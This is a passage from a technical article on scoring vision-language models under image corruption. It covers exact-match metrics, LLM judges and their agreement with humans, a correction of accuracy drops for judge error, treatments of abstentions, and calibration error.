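Researchers still use these rules on degraded images. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, published in November 2026, scores free-text answers about blurred photographs by exact match and answers about blurred documents by ANLS.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use CIDEr for captions and VQA accuracy for questions. Their main subject is attacks, but they also test 15 common corruptions at five severities. They built versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model. One was CLIP, the ordinary encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP that other teams had trained further to resist attacks, and AdvXL-G and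 AdvXLCLIP-L learned from attacked images on a much larger scale. For each corruption, the paper computes

average drop (%) = (S₁ − S₅) / S₁ × 100

where S₁ and S₅ are the scores at severities 1 and 5. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the drops are:

| Vision encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (VQA accuracy) | OK-VQA (VQA accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.3 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| FARE | 51.6 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
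| Sim-CLIP | 49.0 | 17.5 | 18.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 34.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 35.7 | 13.9 | 13.2 |

The AdvXL encoders had smaller average drops than FARE and Sim-CLIP, but Malik and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that AdvXL is more robust across all corruption types. When the corruption reduced contrast, both AdvXL encoders lost more than FARE on all three benchmarks. The ordinary CLIP encoder had the smallest average drop in every column, so by this measure training against attacks didn't improve resistance to everyday damage, although it did help with some corruptions, such as JPEG compression.

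The formula leaves out the score on clean images. If a model scores 80 on clean images, 60 at severity 1 and 54 at severity 5, the average drop is 10%, although the model has lost almost a third of its clean score. The formula therefore understates the harm from corruptions that do most of their damage by severity 1, as frosted-glass blur sometimes did in the tests by Saxena and colleagues. The drop can also be negative. For JPEG compression on VQAv2, AdvXLCLIP-L has a drop of −0.68% because it scored slightly higher at severity 5 than at severity 1.

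The captioning drops are about two to three times as large as the question-answering drops, but this doesn't show that captioning is that much more fragile, because the two metrics have different floors. Under reduced contrast, the model with FARE lost 94.0% of its CIDEr score but only 30.7% of its VQA accuracy on VQAv2. VQAv2 has many yes/no questions, so a model that gets almost no information from the image still answers many correctly, whereas a caption of the wrong scene shares few rare words with the references and scores close to zero. CIDEr's length penalty may widen the gap further.

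### When a fixed rule is good enough

Fixed rules are free to run, give scores that anyone can reproduce years later, and treat the same text identically whether it came from a clean image or a corrupted one. Scores from a model judge can shift when its provider updates the model. String rules can also agree well with human judgments. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of open questions about local knowledge, simple word-overlap metrics correlated above 0.85 with human judgments when comparing whole systems on text-only questions. The paper's explanation is that many of the answers are names, for which matching the exact string makes sense.

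Fixed rules can also keep models in roughly the right order if the answers are short. Ye and colleagues tested four open models, and correcting the wrongly rejected answers changed their order on only two of the benchmarks, each time by swapping two neighbours. But the gaps between neighbours were often smaller than the corrections, so a lead of a point or two meant little. Rankings can be much less reliable when the instruction is looser. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) asked for short answers "if possible" and found that rule-based scores hardly tracked the models' real accuracy.

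A fixed rule is a reasonable choice when the answers are numbers, dates, yes/no or single names, the prompt requires a word or short phrase, and the models follow that format equally well on clean and corrupted images. Testers can check the last condition by comparing answer lengths at each severity of corruption. If answers grow longer as blur increases, some of the drop in score is probably due to wording. Borszukovszki and colleagues point out that answers of one or two words are easier to check automatically but limit how complex the questions can be. A strict format also leaves less room for a response that the image is unreadable.

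ST-VQA shows that a short-answer prompt isn't enough for text read from signs and documents. The tester can also clean up the answers before scoring them, for instance by removing "The answer is" and standardising spaces and hyphens. Ye and colleagues found that a fixed program for repairing the form of answers recovered part of the lost credit. Marking a random sample of rejected answers by hand, separately for clean and corrupted images, is a useful check on any rule. If people would accept 10% of the rejected answers on clean images and 30% on heavily blurred ones, the score depends on how the model phrases its answers as well as how well it sees the image, and the tester can roughly correct the measured drop in accuracy.

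## Scoring free text with a model judge

A string rule can't recognise that "Airfrance" and "Air France" name the same company, but a language model usually can. Many testers therefore give the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer to another model, the judge, and ask it whether the answer is right. The judge handles rewording and hedging far better than a string rule, but it makes mistakes of its own.

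Using a language model to score answers about images goes back at least to LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), by Mañas and colleagues, in which the model rates an answer against reference answers that people gave. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) tried a simpler version on text-only questions. Each judge read the question, the reference and the answer, and returned "True" or "False" with a short explanation. Three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5) judged every answer, and the majority decided. Three people also marked the answers, which covered 100 questions from each of three datasets. In eight of the nine comparisons, the judges' vote gave the tested model a lower accuracy than the people did, and in the ninth the two accuracies were equal. The gap was at most three points on two of the datasets and reached seven on TruthfulQA, whose questions take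 more interpretation to mark.

### Writing the prompt

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to predict whether a vision-language model's answer is correct. Training required many answers marked right or wrong, and they used GPT-5-mini to mark them. Their paper, *Grounded or Guessing?*, includes the full prompt, which asks the judge to compare a student's answer with the ground truth, accept answers that mean the same thing, and "be lenient with minor variations in wording, capitalization, or punctuation". The judge also sees the image and replies only "yes" or "no".

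That is enough for most short answers about clear pictures. It leaves several things undecided that matter more once the picture is damaged. For the shop sign that reads "Hilltop Bakery", blur can produce all of these:

| Answer under blur | What the prompt leaves open | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "It's blurry, but the sign appears to say Hilltop Bakery" | Whether a hedge counts against the answer | Ignore remarks about image quality and mark the answer itself |
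| "Bakery" | Whether part of the name is enough | State how much detail the question requires |
| "Hilltop Bakery, Hilltop Battery or Hillside Brewery" | Whether one correct candidate is enough | Mark it wrong unless the response settles on one |
| "Hilltop Battery" | Whether this is a minor variation | Mark it wrong if the change makes a different word, name or number |
| "The sign is too blurry to read" | Whether declining is an error | Use a third label, as the next section explains |

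If the prompt has no rule for an answer like "Bakery", the judge may score it by a different standard each time. Such answers are rare on clean images and common on blurred ones, so scoring becomes less consistent as the corruption gets more severe.

The phrasing of the rules seems to matter less than their content. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a study of medical image questions, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) had GPT-5-mini mark 200 answers under terse and wordy rewrites of the original instructions. The terse version changed 4.0% of the marks and the wordy version 6.0%. Rerunning the original instructions changed 5.5%, so the rewording had no visible effect beyond the judge's inconsistency.

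The prompt should also hide which version of the image the answer came from. If it reveals that the picture was blurred, the judge might score a vague answer too leniently or a good one too harshly. The tester can mix clean and corrupted answers in random order, send one answer per call, remove severity labels and file names, and leave out the model's answer to the other version. Some answers will still reveal the condition because they include remarks such as "it's blurry". Editing these out would change the answer being scored.

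If a model gives exactly the same answer to the clean and the corrupted image, the judge should mark it once and the tester should use that mark for both. Otherwise, some of the 5.5% of marks that are unstable will make it look as if corruption had turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

### Which image the judge should see

A judge can score from the text alone, or also use the clean or corrupted image. A text-only judge costs little to run, and damage to the image can't affect it. But it can recognise "Kyoto, Japan" as true only if it has learned that the Togetsukyo Bridge is in Kyoto, and it can't confirm a correct detail that the reference omits.

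A judge that sees the clean image can check the details in an answer against it. A judge that sees the corrupted image can tell only whether the answer is a reasonable reading of that image, not whether it is true. This judge can also tell which condition is being tested, which the tester was trying to hide. If the judge sees an image at all, the clean one is the better choice, since the reference normally comes from it.

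In the medical study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced each image with a black picture, asked the models the same questions again and gave the judge the original image when it scored the new answers. Accuracy on open questions fell from 56.7% to 15.1% on SLAKE, a set about X-rays and other scans, and from 17.9% to 3.5% on PATH-VQA, which uses microscope images of tissue.

A judge that sees the image can still miss errors in an answer. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in good answers to 600 prompts about images, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador, and people checked that each change made the answer worse. Four strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B) then judged the answers. When they had only the image and the prompt to score an answer against, they gave between 24.6% and 47.6% of the flawed answers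 the same score as the original, depending on the judge and the instructions. Instructions that named the qualities to check worked better than a general rubric.

Having the original answer as a reference helped, but the judges still gave full marks to between 15.1% and 21.8% of the flawed answers. Some of the planted "errors" turned out to be paraphrases that deserved full marks, but only 17.3% to 26.1% of these got them. A flawed answer was therefore nearly as likely to get full marks as a harmless paraphrase. These cases are hard by design, with one small change in an otherwise good and sometimes long answer, and full marks is a strict standard. For captions and other long answers, scoring each detail separately looks much safer than giving the whole text a single score.

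Some of the planted errors resemble the effect of blur on an answer. One type replaces a specific term with a general one, such as changing "a woman in a Tesla" to "a woman in a vehicle". Khan and colleagues count this as an error that should lower the score. Another tester could reasonably accept the general answer as true, and would then find fewer faults in the same judges.

### R-Bench's protocol

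In R-Bench, a benchmark of corrupted images, Li and colleagues used a text-only GPT model as the judge and scored each answer format differently. Multiple-choice answers get 0 or 1. A program checks the letter, and if the model replied with something other than a letter, the judge decides whether the reply means the same as the correct option. For short answers, the judge compares the reply with the reference and scores its completeness, precision and relevance from 0 to 1. For captions, it scores how well the reply matches each point in the reference.

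Suppose a reference caption makes four points: a parked car, a green logo, fluorescent ceiling lights and a concrete floor. A reply that mentions the car, the logo and "some lights" but leaves out the floor might score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.625. If only matched points count, inventing a green exit sign does not lower the score. A model that leaves things out when the image is blurred would then lose more points than a model that makes things up.

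Scoring answers between 0 and 1 allows partial credit for half-right answers, but it also gives credit to wrong ones. In the paper's weather question, where the reference is "clear", "sunny" scores 0.8 and "rainy" scores 0.3. A model whose answer changes from "sunny" to "rainy" has gone from right to wrong but loses only 0.5 points.

Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation of each item five times and took a weighted average. The paper doesn't give the weights or specify whether the tested model answered again each time or only the judge repeated its marking. Repeating the answers shows how much the tested model varies, while repeating the marking shows how much the judge varies. Neither removes a consistent mistake, such as a judge always rejecting a correct synonym.

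R-Bench used a GPT model as the judge, and two of the 20 models it tested were also GPT models, including the top scorer, GPT-4o. Judges may favour answers like their own, and the paper doesn't test for this. It also doesn't compare the judge's marks with human ones, so the size of the judge's errors is unknown.

### How often judges agree with people

The medical study compared its judge's marks with a person's. GPT-5-mini marked every answer using the real image and the reference. Khanmohammadi and colleagues then drew 200 free-form answers, half that the judge had accepted and half that it had rejected. They took 100 each from SLAKE and PATH-VQA, with 20 from each of five models on each dataset and no image used twice. One of the paper's authors, who is not a medical expert, marked all 200 without seeing the judge's marks. The two agreed on 96.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.930, somewhat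 higher than the 0.864 that GPT-5.4 reached in the VISTAQA comparison.

In six of the seven disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the person would have accepted. All seven came from four kinds of question, including questions about organs and positions, which together had 45 items. The judge and the person agreed on the other 155 items. Answers about organs and positions are probably hard to score because they can be right at several levels of detail, and blur tends to produce more answers like that.

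The 96.5% may be slightly flattering. When the team ran the same instructions again, agreement with the person was 93.0%. They also tried two other judges on the 200 answers, of which the person had marked 105 right and 95 wrong:

| Judge | Marked right | Right answers rejected (of 105) | Wrong answers accepted (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 1 | 5 |
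| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 1 | 15 |

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person on 92.0% of the answers, close to the other judges' rates, but nearly all of its mistakes favored the models. It scored the same answers 9.5 points higher than GPT-5-mini did.

The audit in *Grounded or Guessing?* has a similar design. Khanmohammadi and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of seven datasets, again half accepted and half rejected by the judge, and one author marked them without seeing the judge's decisions. The author left out two of the 350 because their long references allowed no clear verdict. On the other 348, the author and the judge agreed 98.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.966. In three of the six disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that the author rejected, and in the other three it rejected an answer that the author accepted.

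Four of those seven datasets contain only multiple-choice or yes/no questions, which are easy to mark. On the other three, agreement was 144 out of 148, or 97.3%. It was lowest on questions about financial charts, at 93.9%, where all three disagreements were right answers that the judge rejected.

The judge is also accurate on closed questions, where a string rule might seem sufficient. In the medical study, GPT-5-mini and a string matcher disagreed on 2,682 of 128,613 closed questions. The annotator reviewed 150 of these cases and agreed with the judge in 91.3%. All of the study's judging cost about $41.

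These are good results for short answers, but in both studies people checked the judge only on answers to the original images, not to blurred, noisy or compressed ones. R-Bench did use a judge on answers to such images, but reports no human check. The medical study's judge marked 66,017 answers to black pictures, but none of these were among the 200 audited answers. Applying the 96.5% to a corruption test therefore assumes that the judge is as good with hedged, vague and half-read answers as with ordinary ones. The pattern of disagreements in the medical audit suggests that it is worse with them.

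### What happens when the judge changes

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, measured how much a score depends on the judge. They removed the options from six multiple-choice video benchmarks and had four systems answer in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini then rated the same answers from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option.

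The two judges' average ratings differed by as much as 14.7 points. The largest gap was on NExT-QA, a benchmark about everyday videos, where the Claude judge gave one video-searching system's answers an average of 68.0 and the GPT judge gave them 53.3. When the team counted ratings of 80 and above as correct and the rest as wrong, the largest difference was still 11.9 points.

The cut-off matters even more. When Piercy and colleagues compared accuracy with and without answer options, the average gap ranged from 13.0 to 42.2 points depending on the cut-off. Judges with similar average ratings can also count different shares of answers as correct. On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, the two judges gave one system average ratings of 58.2 and 58.0 but counted 22.6% and 30.2% of its answers as correct.

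The choice of judge can change which system scores higher. On the Perception Test benchmark, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answering directly from the video, scored 65.6% with the Claude judge, while an agent system called Gaia scored 64.1%. With the GPT judge, Gaia scored 70.9% and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 64.5%.

Repeated runs would not reveal any of this. The team scored 77 of its results three times each, and the typical standard deviation was 0.03 points, with a maximum of 0.65. In the medical study, 5.5% of individual marks changed on a second run. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, but not in measures that follow each question from the clean to the corrupted image.

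The difference in strictness between these judges depended on the answers they scored. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the GPT judge was 9.2 points stricter on NExT-QA and 7.6 points more lenient on EgoSchema. If one judge were always ten points stricter than another, the measured drop would be the same with either. But clean-image and corrupted-image answers are also different sets, so a judge's strictness could easily differ between them. Testers should at least use one judge, in one fixed version, with one prompt and one cut-off for both sets.

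### How judge errors distort the drop

Two numbers describe a judge that gives right-or-wrong marks. Let s be the share of right answers that it accepts and t the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is p, then

observed accuracy = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)

The first term counts the right answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge gives scores between 0 and 1, s is the average score of right answers and 1 − t is the average score of wrong ones.

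Model A from the earlier example has a true accuracy of 0.90 on clean images and 0.72 on corrupted ones. With s = 0.95 and t = 0.90, the judge reports

clean: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865

corrupted: 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.10 × 0.28 = 0.712

and the drop appears as 0.153 instead of 0.18. When s and t are the same on both sets of images, the true drop always shrinks by the factor s + t − 1, here 0.85. Using the counts from the table of three judges, the factor is about 0.93 for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.83 for Gemini 3 Flash, so an 18-point drop would appear as roughly 17 points with either of the first two and 15 with the last. In the weather illustration from R-Bench, right and wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.3, and the factor is only 0.5.

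As with string rules, the larger problem comes when the judge behaves differently on corrupted-image answers:

| Judge | Clean | Corrupted | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.180 |
| s = 0.95 and t = 0.90 on both | 0.865 | 0.712 | 0.153 |
| s falls to 0.85 on corrupted images | 0.865 | 0.640 | 0.225 |
| t falls to 0.80 on corrupted images | 0.865 | 0.740 | 0.125 |

A fall in s makes the model look more fragile than it is, just as exact match does when it rejects hedged answers. A fall in t means that the judge accepts more wrong answers, perhaps near misses such as "Hilltop Battery", and hides part of the damage. In general, if s and t apply to clean images and s′ and t′ to corrupted ones,

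apparent drop = (s + t − 1)(p − p′) + (s − s′)p′ − (t − t′)(1 − p′)

where p and p′ are the true accuracies on clean and corrupted images. The last two terms don't depend on the true drop at all, so they matter most when that drop is small. Model B really loses 6 points, from 0.60 to 0.54. If s falls from 0.95 to 0.85 for this model too, the judge reports a drop of 10.5.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

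A tester who knows s and t can solve the first formula for the true accuracy:

p = (observed accuracy + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the corrupted images in the third row, where s is 0.85 and t is 0.90, this gives (0.640 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.72, which is correct. If the tester had measured s only on clean-image answers and used 0.95, the formula would give 0.54 / 0.85, or about 0.635, and the corrected drop would be 26.5 points. That is further from the true drop of 18 points than the uncorrected figure of 22.5. The tester therefore has to measure s and t separately on clean-image and corrupted-image answers.

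Even with a single judge and prompt, s can vary a lot. In the medical audit, the person accepted 6% of the answers that the judge had rejected on both SLAKE and PATH-VQA. But the judge had rejected 43% of the open answers on SLAKE and 82% on PATH-VQA, so it rejected many more right answers on PATH-VQA. Weighting the audit's counts by these shares gives an s of about 0.96 on SLAKE and 0.78 on PATH-VQA. The PATH-VQA figure is very uncertain because it depends on three answers out of 50, and anything from about 0.57 to 0.94 would fit. Still, it suggests that s can be lower where models do badly, as they do on corrupted images.

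The weighting step is easy to miss. A sample that is half accepted and half rejected, as in both audits, doesn't give s and t directly, because real benchmarks rarely split evenly. It does give the share of accepted answers that are really right, u, and the share of rejected answers that are really right, v. The true accuracy then follows without s or t:

p = observed accuracy × u + (1 − observed accuracy) × v

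Of 1,000 corrupted-image answers from the third row, the judge accepts 640, of which 612 are right, and rejects 360, of which 108 are right. So u is 0.956, v is 0.30, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.72. Khanmohammadi and colleagues corrected their medical scores this way, which raised measured accuracy on the open questions by 2.6 points on SLAKE and 4.6 on PATH-VQA.

If a tester hand-marks 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from each set of images, 400 in all, sampling error alone would leave the corrected drop in this example uncertain by about five points either way, which is about as large as the distortion the tester is trying to remove. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many marks. Hand-marking this many answers for every corruption at every severity isn't realistic, so a tester would probably pool several corruptions at the same severity and accept that the judge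 may handle noise and blur differently.

Running the model on black images gives a partial check of t without hand-marking. On open questions that are nearly impossible to guess, almost every answer to a black image is wrong, so the accuracy the judge reports is roughly an upper bound on the share of wrong answers it accepts. That accuracy was 3.5% on PATH-VQA's open questions, so GPT-5-mini accepted less than about 4% of the wrong answers. The judge could accept more under moderate blur, because a model that partly reads a sign gives wrong answers much closer to the reference than its guesses about a black image.

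## Scoring refusals and stated confidence

A judge can put a reply like "The sign is too blurry to read", which researchers call an abstention, in its own category, but the tester still has to decide how many points it earns. Researchers have marked abstentions wrong, marked them right, left them out of the results or counted them separately, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

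### Why "I can't tell" has no agreed mark

If a model replies that it can't read a blurred sign, the reply doesn't match the reference answer, "Hilltop Bakery", but it may be the best anyone could give from that image. If people can still read the sign through the blur, the model has missed something visible; otherwise, any specific answer would be a guess. Testers often don't know which case applies, because few of them show the damaged images to people.

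Borszukovszki and colleagues marked the models' answers by hand. At high corruption severities, the models sometimes declined to answer, which the team considered desirable in a model that can detect its limits. They therefore had reason not to mark these replies wrong, but they couldn't mark them right either, because the replies didn't answer the question.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* avoids the problem by sorting the questions beforehand. The benchmark blurs single labels or numbers in scientific charts, and human annotators confirm whether the missing item can be worked out from the rest of the chart. If the value printed on a bar is blurred but the axis still shows the bar's height, the model should work out the value. If a dataset's name is blurred and appears nowhere else in the chart, the model should admit that it can't read it. The results support this split, since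 specific answers given despite the blur were right 14% to 66% of the time for recoverable items, depending on the model, and 5% to 14% of the time for the others.

### Four ways to score it

Two more invented models, X and Y, each receive the same 100 questions about blurred images. X answers all of them and gets 60 right. Y answers 60, gets 50 of those right and declines the other 40.

| Treatment of declined questions | Score | Model X | Model Y |
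|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | right / all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Leave them out | right / questions answered | 60% | 83% |
| Give them their own label | right, wrong, declined | 60, 40, 0 | 50, 10, 40 |
| Give them zero and penalise wrong answers | (right − c × wrong) / all questions, here with c = 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Plain accuracy counts declined questions as wrong. Every question stays in the total, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

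A scoring method can penalize refusals even if testers didn't intend it to. In MMCBench, which scores captions by their similarity to the clean image, CogVLM came first with 857 points out of a possible 2,900 and MiniGPT-v2 came last with 442. Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that MiniGPT-v2 tended to avoid captioning corrupted images. A refusal has little similarity to the clean image, so it scores low. MiniGPT-v2 may also see badly, but the ranking can't distinguish poor perception from refusal to describe an image.

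Leaving declined questions out of the score rewards models for declining difficult questions. A model that answers the easiest question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100%. Borszukovszki and colleagues used this method and acknowledge that it can lower the recorded error rate.

Giving refusals their own label keeps them distinct from both right and wrong answers. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images that OpenAI released in 2024, uses the labels correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) applies a similar split to answers about medical images, which it degrades with noise or blur in 14 steps, ending with a black image. The shares of the three labels don't rank models by themselves. If one model has more right answers and another has fewer wrong ones, the ranking depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to each.

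*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* puts each question to the model twice, once with permission to say that it doesn't know and once without. The second run shows what the model would have answered if it had to, which helps a tester judge whether the model was right to decline. The comparison is imperfect because changing the prompt can alter answers for other reasons.

The penalty makes the trade explicit. Whitehead and colleagues introduced this kind of score, which they call effective reliability, in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022). A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. For the two models:

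X: (60 − 40c) / 100

Y: (50 − 10c) / 100

The scores are equal when 10 = 30c, so X leads if c is below 1/3 and Y leads if it is above.

The penalty also implies how sure a model should be before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, and declining earns 0. Answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1/3, the model should answer if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The threshold is 50% with c = 1 and 90% with c = 9. X and Y tie at c = 1/3 because X answered 40 more questions than Y and got 10 more right and 30 more wrong, a 25% success rate on the extra answers.

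The right penalty c depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Misreading a medicine label is much worse than declining to read it, while a wrong guess about a holiday photo does little harm. Testers should fix c before they see the results and report scores for more than one value. If they want the models to weigh the risk, the prompt should also state the penalty. If it doesn't, the score partly measures how well each model's default caution matches the chosen penalty.

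Some testers go further and reward models for declining to answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed key details from 539 text-only questions so that nobody could answer them. Their judge marked a request for clarification as correct and any specific answer as incorrect. A corruption test could score refusals this way on images that people can't read, but only if the tester has checked that people can't read them. Otherwise, a model could earn points by declining on images that a person would read easily.

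### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

X has a coverage of 100% and Y of 60%. Y's 83% accuracy is therefore measured on a different and probably easier set of questions than X's 60%, so reporting the accuracies without coverage would make Y look clearly better.

The problem gets worse when the tester compares clean and corrupted images, because models decline more as the damage increases. Suppose Y answered all 100 questions on the clean images and got 75 right. These are its results under each treatment:

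| Treatment | Clean | Blurred | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined questions count as wrong | 75% | 50% | −25 points |
| Declined questions left out | 75% | 83% | +8 points |
| Penalty with c = 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

If the tester leaves out the declined questions, blur appears to have improved Y. A partial remedy is to score both conditions on the 60 questions that Y answered under blur. If Y got 57 of those right on the clean images, its accuracy fell from 95% to 83%, a drop of 12 points at 60% coverage. That comparison is fair for those 60 questions but leaves out the 40 that Y declined, so the coverage figure has to accompany it.

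Testers can also compare two models at the same coverage. They can rank X's answers by confidence and keep the top 60. If 52 of those are right, X has an accuracy of 87% at 60% coverage and is ahead of Y. The result then depends on how well X's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Replies that decline and answer at once

The judge needs a rule for which replies count as refusals, because many replies decline only partly. Borszukovszki and colleagues showed GPT-4 Vision a photograph of a sheep with an ear tag and asked what was on the sheep, adding more noise each time. The model correctly mentioned the tag on the clean image and at the lowest severity. At the next two severities, it replied that there was nothing unusual, with 95% and then 100% confidence. At the fourth, it described a blue blanket, with 90% confidence. At the fifth, it replied that it couldn't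 make out what was on the sheep, but it still answered the prompt's request for a confidence score with 30%. The team counted this as a refusal, whereas a program that looks for a number in the reply would have counted it as an answer.

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, a judge records separately whether each reply admits a problem and whether it supplies an answer. When asked directly about blurred items that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the chart, GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty in 8% of cases and made up an answer in 96%. These figures add up to 104%, so at least 4% of its replies did both. In one case, it gave the blurred label "Academic Funding" as "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart.

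A workable rule is to count a reply as declining only if it commits to no answer. The tester then marks "It's blurry, but it looks like Hilltop Bakery" like any other answer. This rule suits a score that penalizes wrong answers, because hedging shouldn't remove the penalty. A tester who wants to know whether models warn users can also record the hedge.

Models sometimes refuse for reasons unrelated to legibility. Gemini Pro Vision refused eight times because an image conflicted with its safety settings, although none of the pictures was explicit. Borszukovszki and colleagues think it probably misclassified heavy distortion as explicit content. Such replies give the user neither an answer nor a useful warning, so they are worth counting separately from replies such as "the image is too blurred", as are empty replies. A person should check a sample of the judge's decisions on corrupted-image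 replies, as with its other marks.

### How the question affects declining

How often a model declines depends heavily on the prompt. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added computer-generated fog to 1,000 photographs, reducing visibility from 250 m down to about 2 m. Five small open models had to identify the object inside a red box from four options. One version of the prompt added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and another added "I don't know" instead.

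At a visibility of 7.8 m, Qwen3-VL-2B was right on only 38% of the questions when it had to pick an object. When it could refuse, it chose the longer refusal option 85% of the time but "I don't know" only 53% of the time. InternVL3.5-2B was less sensitive to the wording, at 97% and 85%, and for Gemma-4-E2B the wording made almost no difference. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option on 96% of the clean images, although it could identify 85% of the objects when it had to answer.

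Declining early can also lose right answers. At 15.6 m, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 74% of the time without the option to decline, and with it, the model declined 64% of the questions. Even if it declined all 26 in 100 that it would have got wrong, it also declined 38 that it would have got right. Under the penalty score, declining those 64 questions raised the score only if c was above 38/26, or about 1.5. If the model declined fewer of the questions it would have got wrong, the break-even value would be higher.

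The form of the question matters even more than the wording. Fauzan and Surya also offered the longer option on yes/no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a bus. At 7.8 m, four of the five models chose it on at most 10% of these questions. In the thickest fog, those four almost never chose it and answered "no" nearly every time.

Lan and colleagues found a similar reluctance when they added "unknown" as an answer option to the yes/no questions about objects in POPE. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose "unknown".

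| Model | Clean image | Three-quarters blacked out | 75% noise mixed in | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 5 | 81 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 9 | 78 | 0 |
| Molmo-7B | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| The other four models | 0 | 0 | 0–3 | 0–11 |

Two models chose "unknown" on about 80% of the noisy images but never when the image was missing. These choices can be consistent, because "no" is a defensible answer to whether an object is present when there is no image, while heavy noise looks like a picture with something hidden in it.

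Declining was also most justified for these two models, because they had the lowest accuracy of the seven on noisy images without the "unknown" option. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60% and Gemma-3-12B scored 54%, where guessing gives 50%. If a tester counted "unknown" as wrong, Qwen3-VL-32B could score at most 19% and Gemma-3-12B at most 22%. A model that answers "no" to everything would score 50% on the same questions and look far more robust. With a penalty of c = 1, that model would score 0, and the two cautious models would beat it if they got more than half of the questions they did answer right.

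The way a free-text prompt asks about an image affects how often models admit they can't read it, even though the prompt doesn't list "unknown" as an option. In the chart benchmark, GPT-5.2 admitted that a blurred item was unreadable in 23% of its open-ended descriptions, but in only 8% of its answers to direct questions about that item. One explanation suggested in the benchmark paper is that direct questions push models towards definite answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 59% for descriptions and 71% for direct questions. None of the other six models went above 19% on direct questions. A corruption test that asks only direct questions will therefore record few refusals from most of these models, but this doesn't mean they can read the images.

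The severity range can also hide refusals. Fauzan and Surya estimate that the five fog levels from ImageNet-C correspond to visibility from roughly 110 m down to 55 m. All five models stayed within five points of their clean accuracy at those levels. At 62.5 m in Fauzan and Surya's own fog, most of the models chose the longer option on only 8% to 12% of the questions. A tester who stops at the standard severities would learn almost nothing about whether the models stop answering when they should.

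### What calibration error measures

Instead of declining, a model can answer and state how sure it is. The usual test of those statements is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

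Suppose a model states 90% confidence for 80 answers and 50% for another 20. If 60 of the first group are right, that group's accuracy is 75%, which is 15 points below the stated confidence. If 12 of the second group are right, that group's accuracy is 60%, which is 10 points above. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers, so it is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 points, where 0 is a perfect score.

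Borszukovszki and colleagues used ECE to measure how closely the stated confidence of three models from 2023 and 2024 matched their accuracy under the three corruptions. They prompted the models for a confidence between 0 and 100% after each answer, and most of the values were between 80% and 100%.

On the 36 easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while confidence hardly moved. Average confidence was above accuracy for every model and corruption. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose with severity in all nine combinations of model and corruption, but only very slightly for blur and JPEG compression. The trend was much clearer on the 29 tricky questions, where a straight-line fit against severity explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE, compared with 11% to 93% on the easy questions.

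For the 13 counting tasks, the team asked the models for a range with a 95% chance of containing the true number. Most of the time, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. Corruption made little difference because the models were already failing on the clean images. Across 208 counting replies per model, GPT-4 Vision declined to answer 9 times, and Gemini 2 and Claude never declined.

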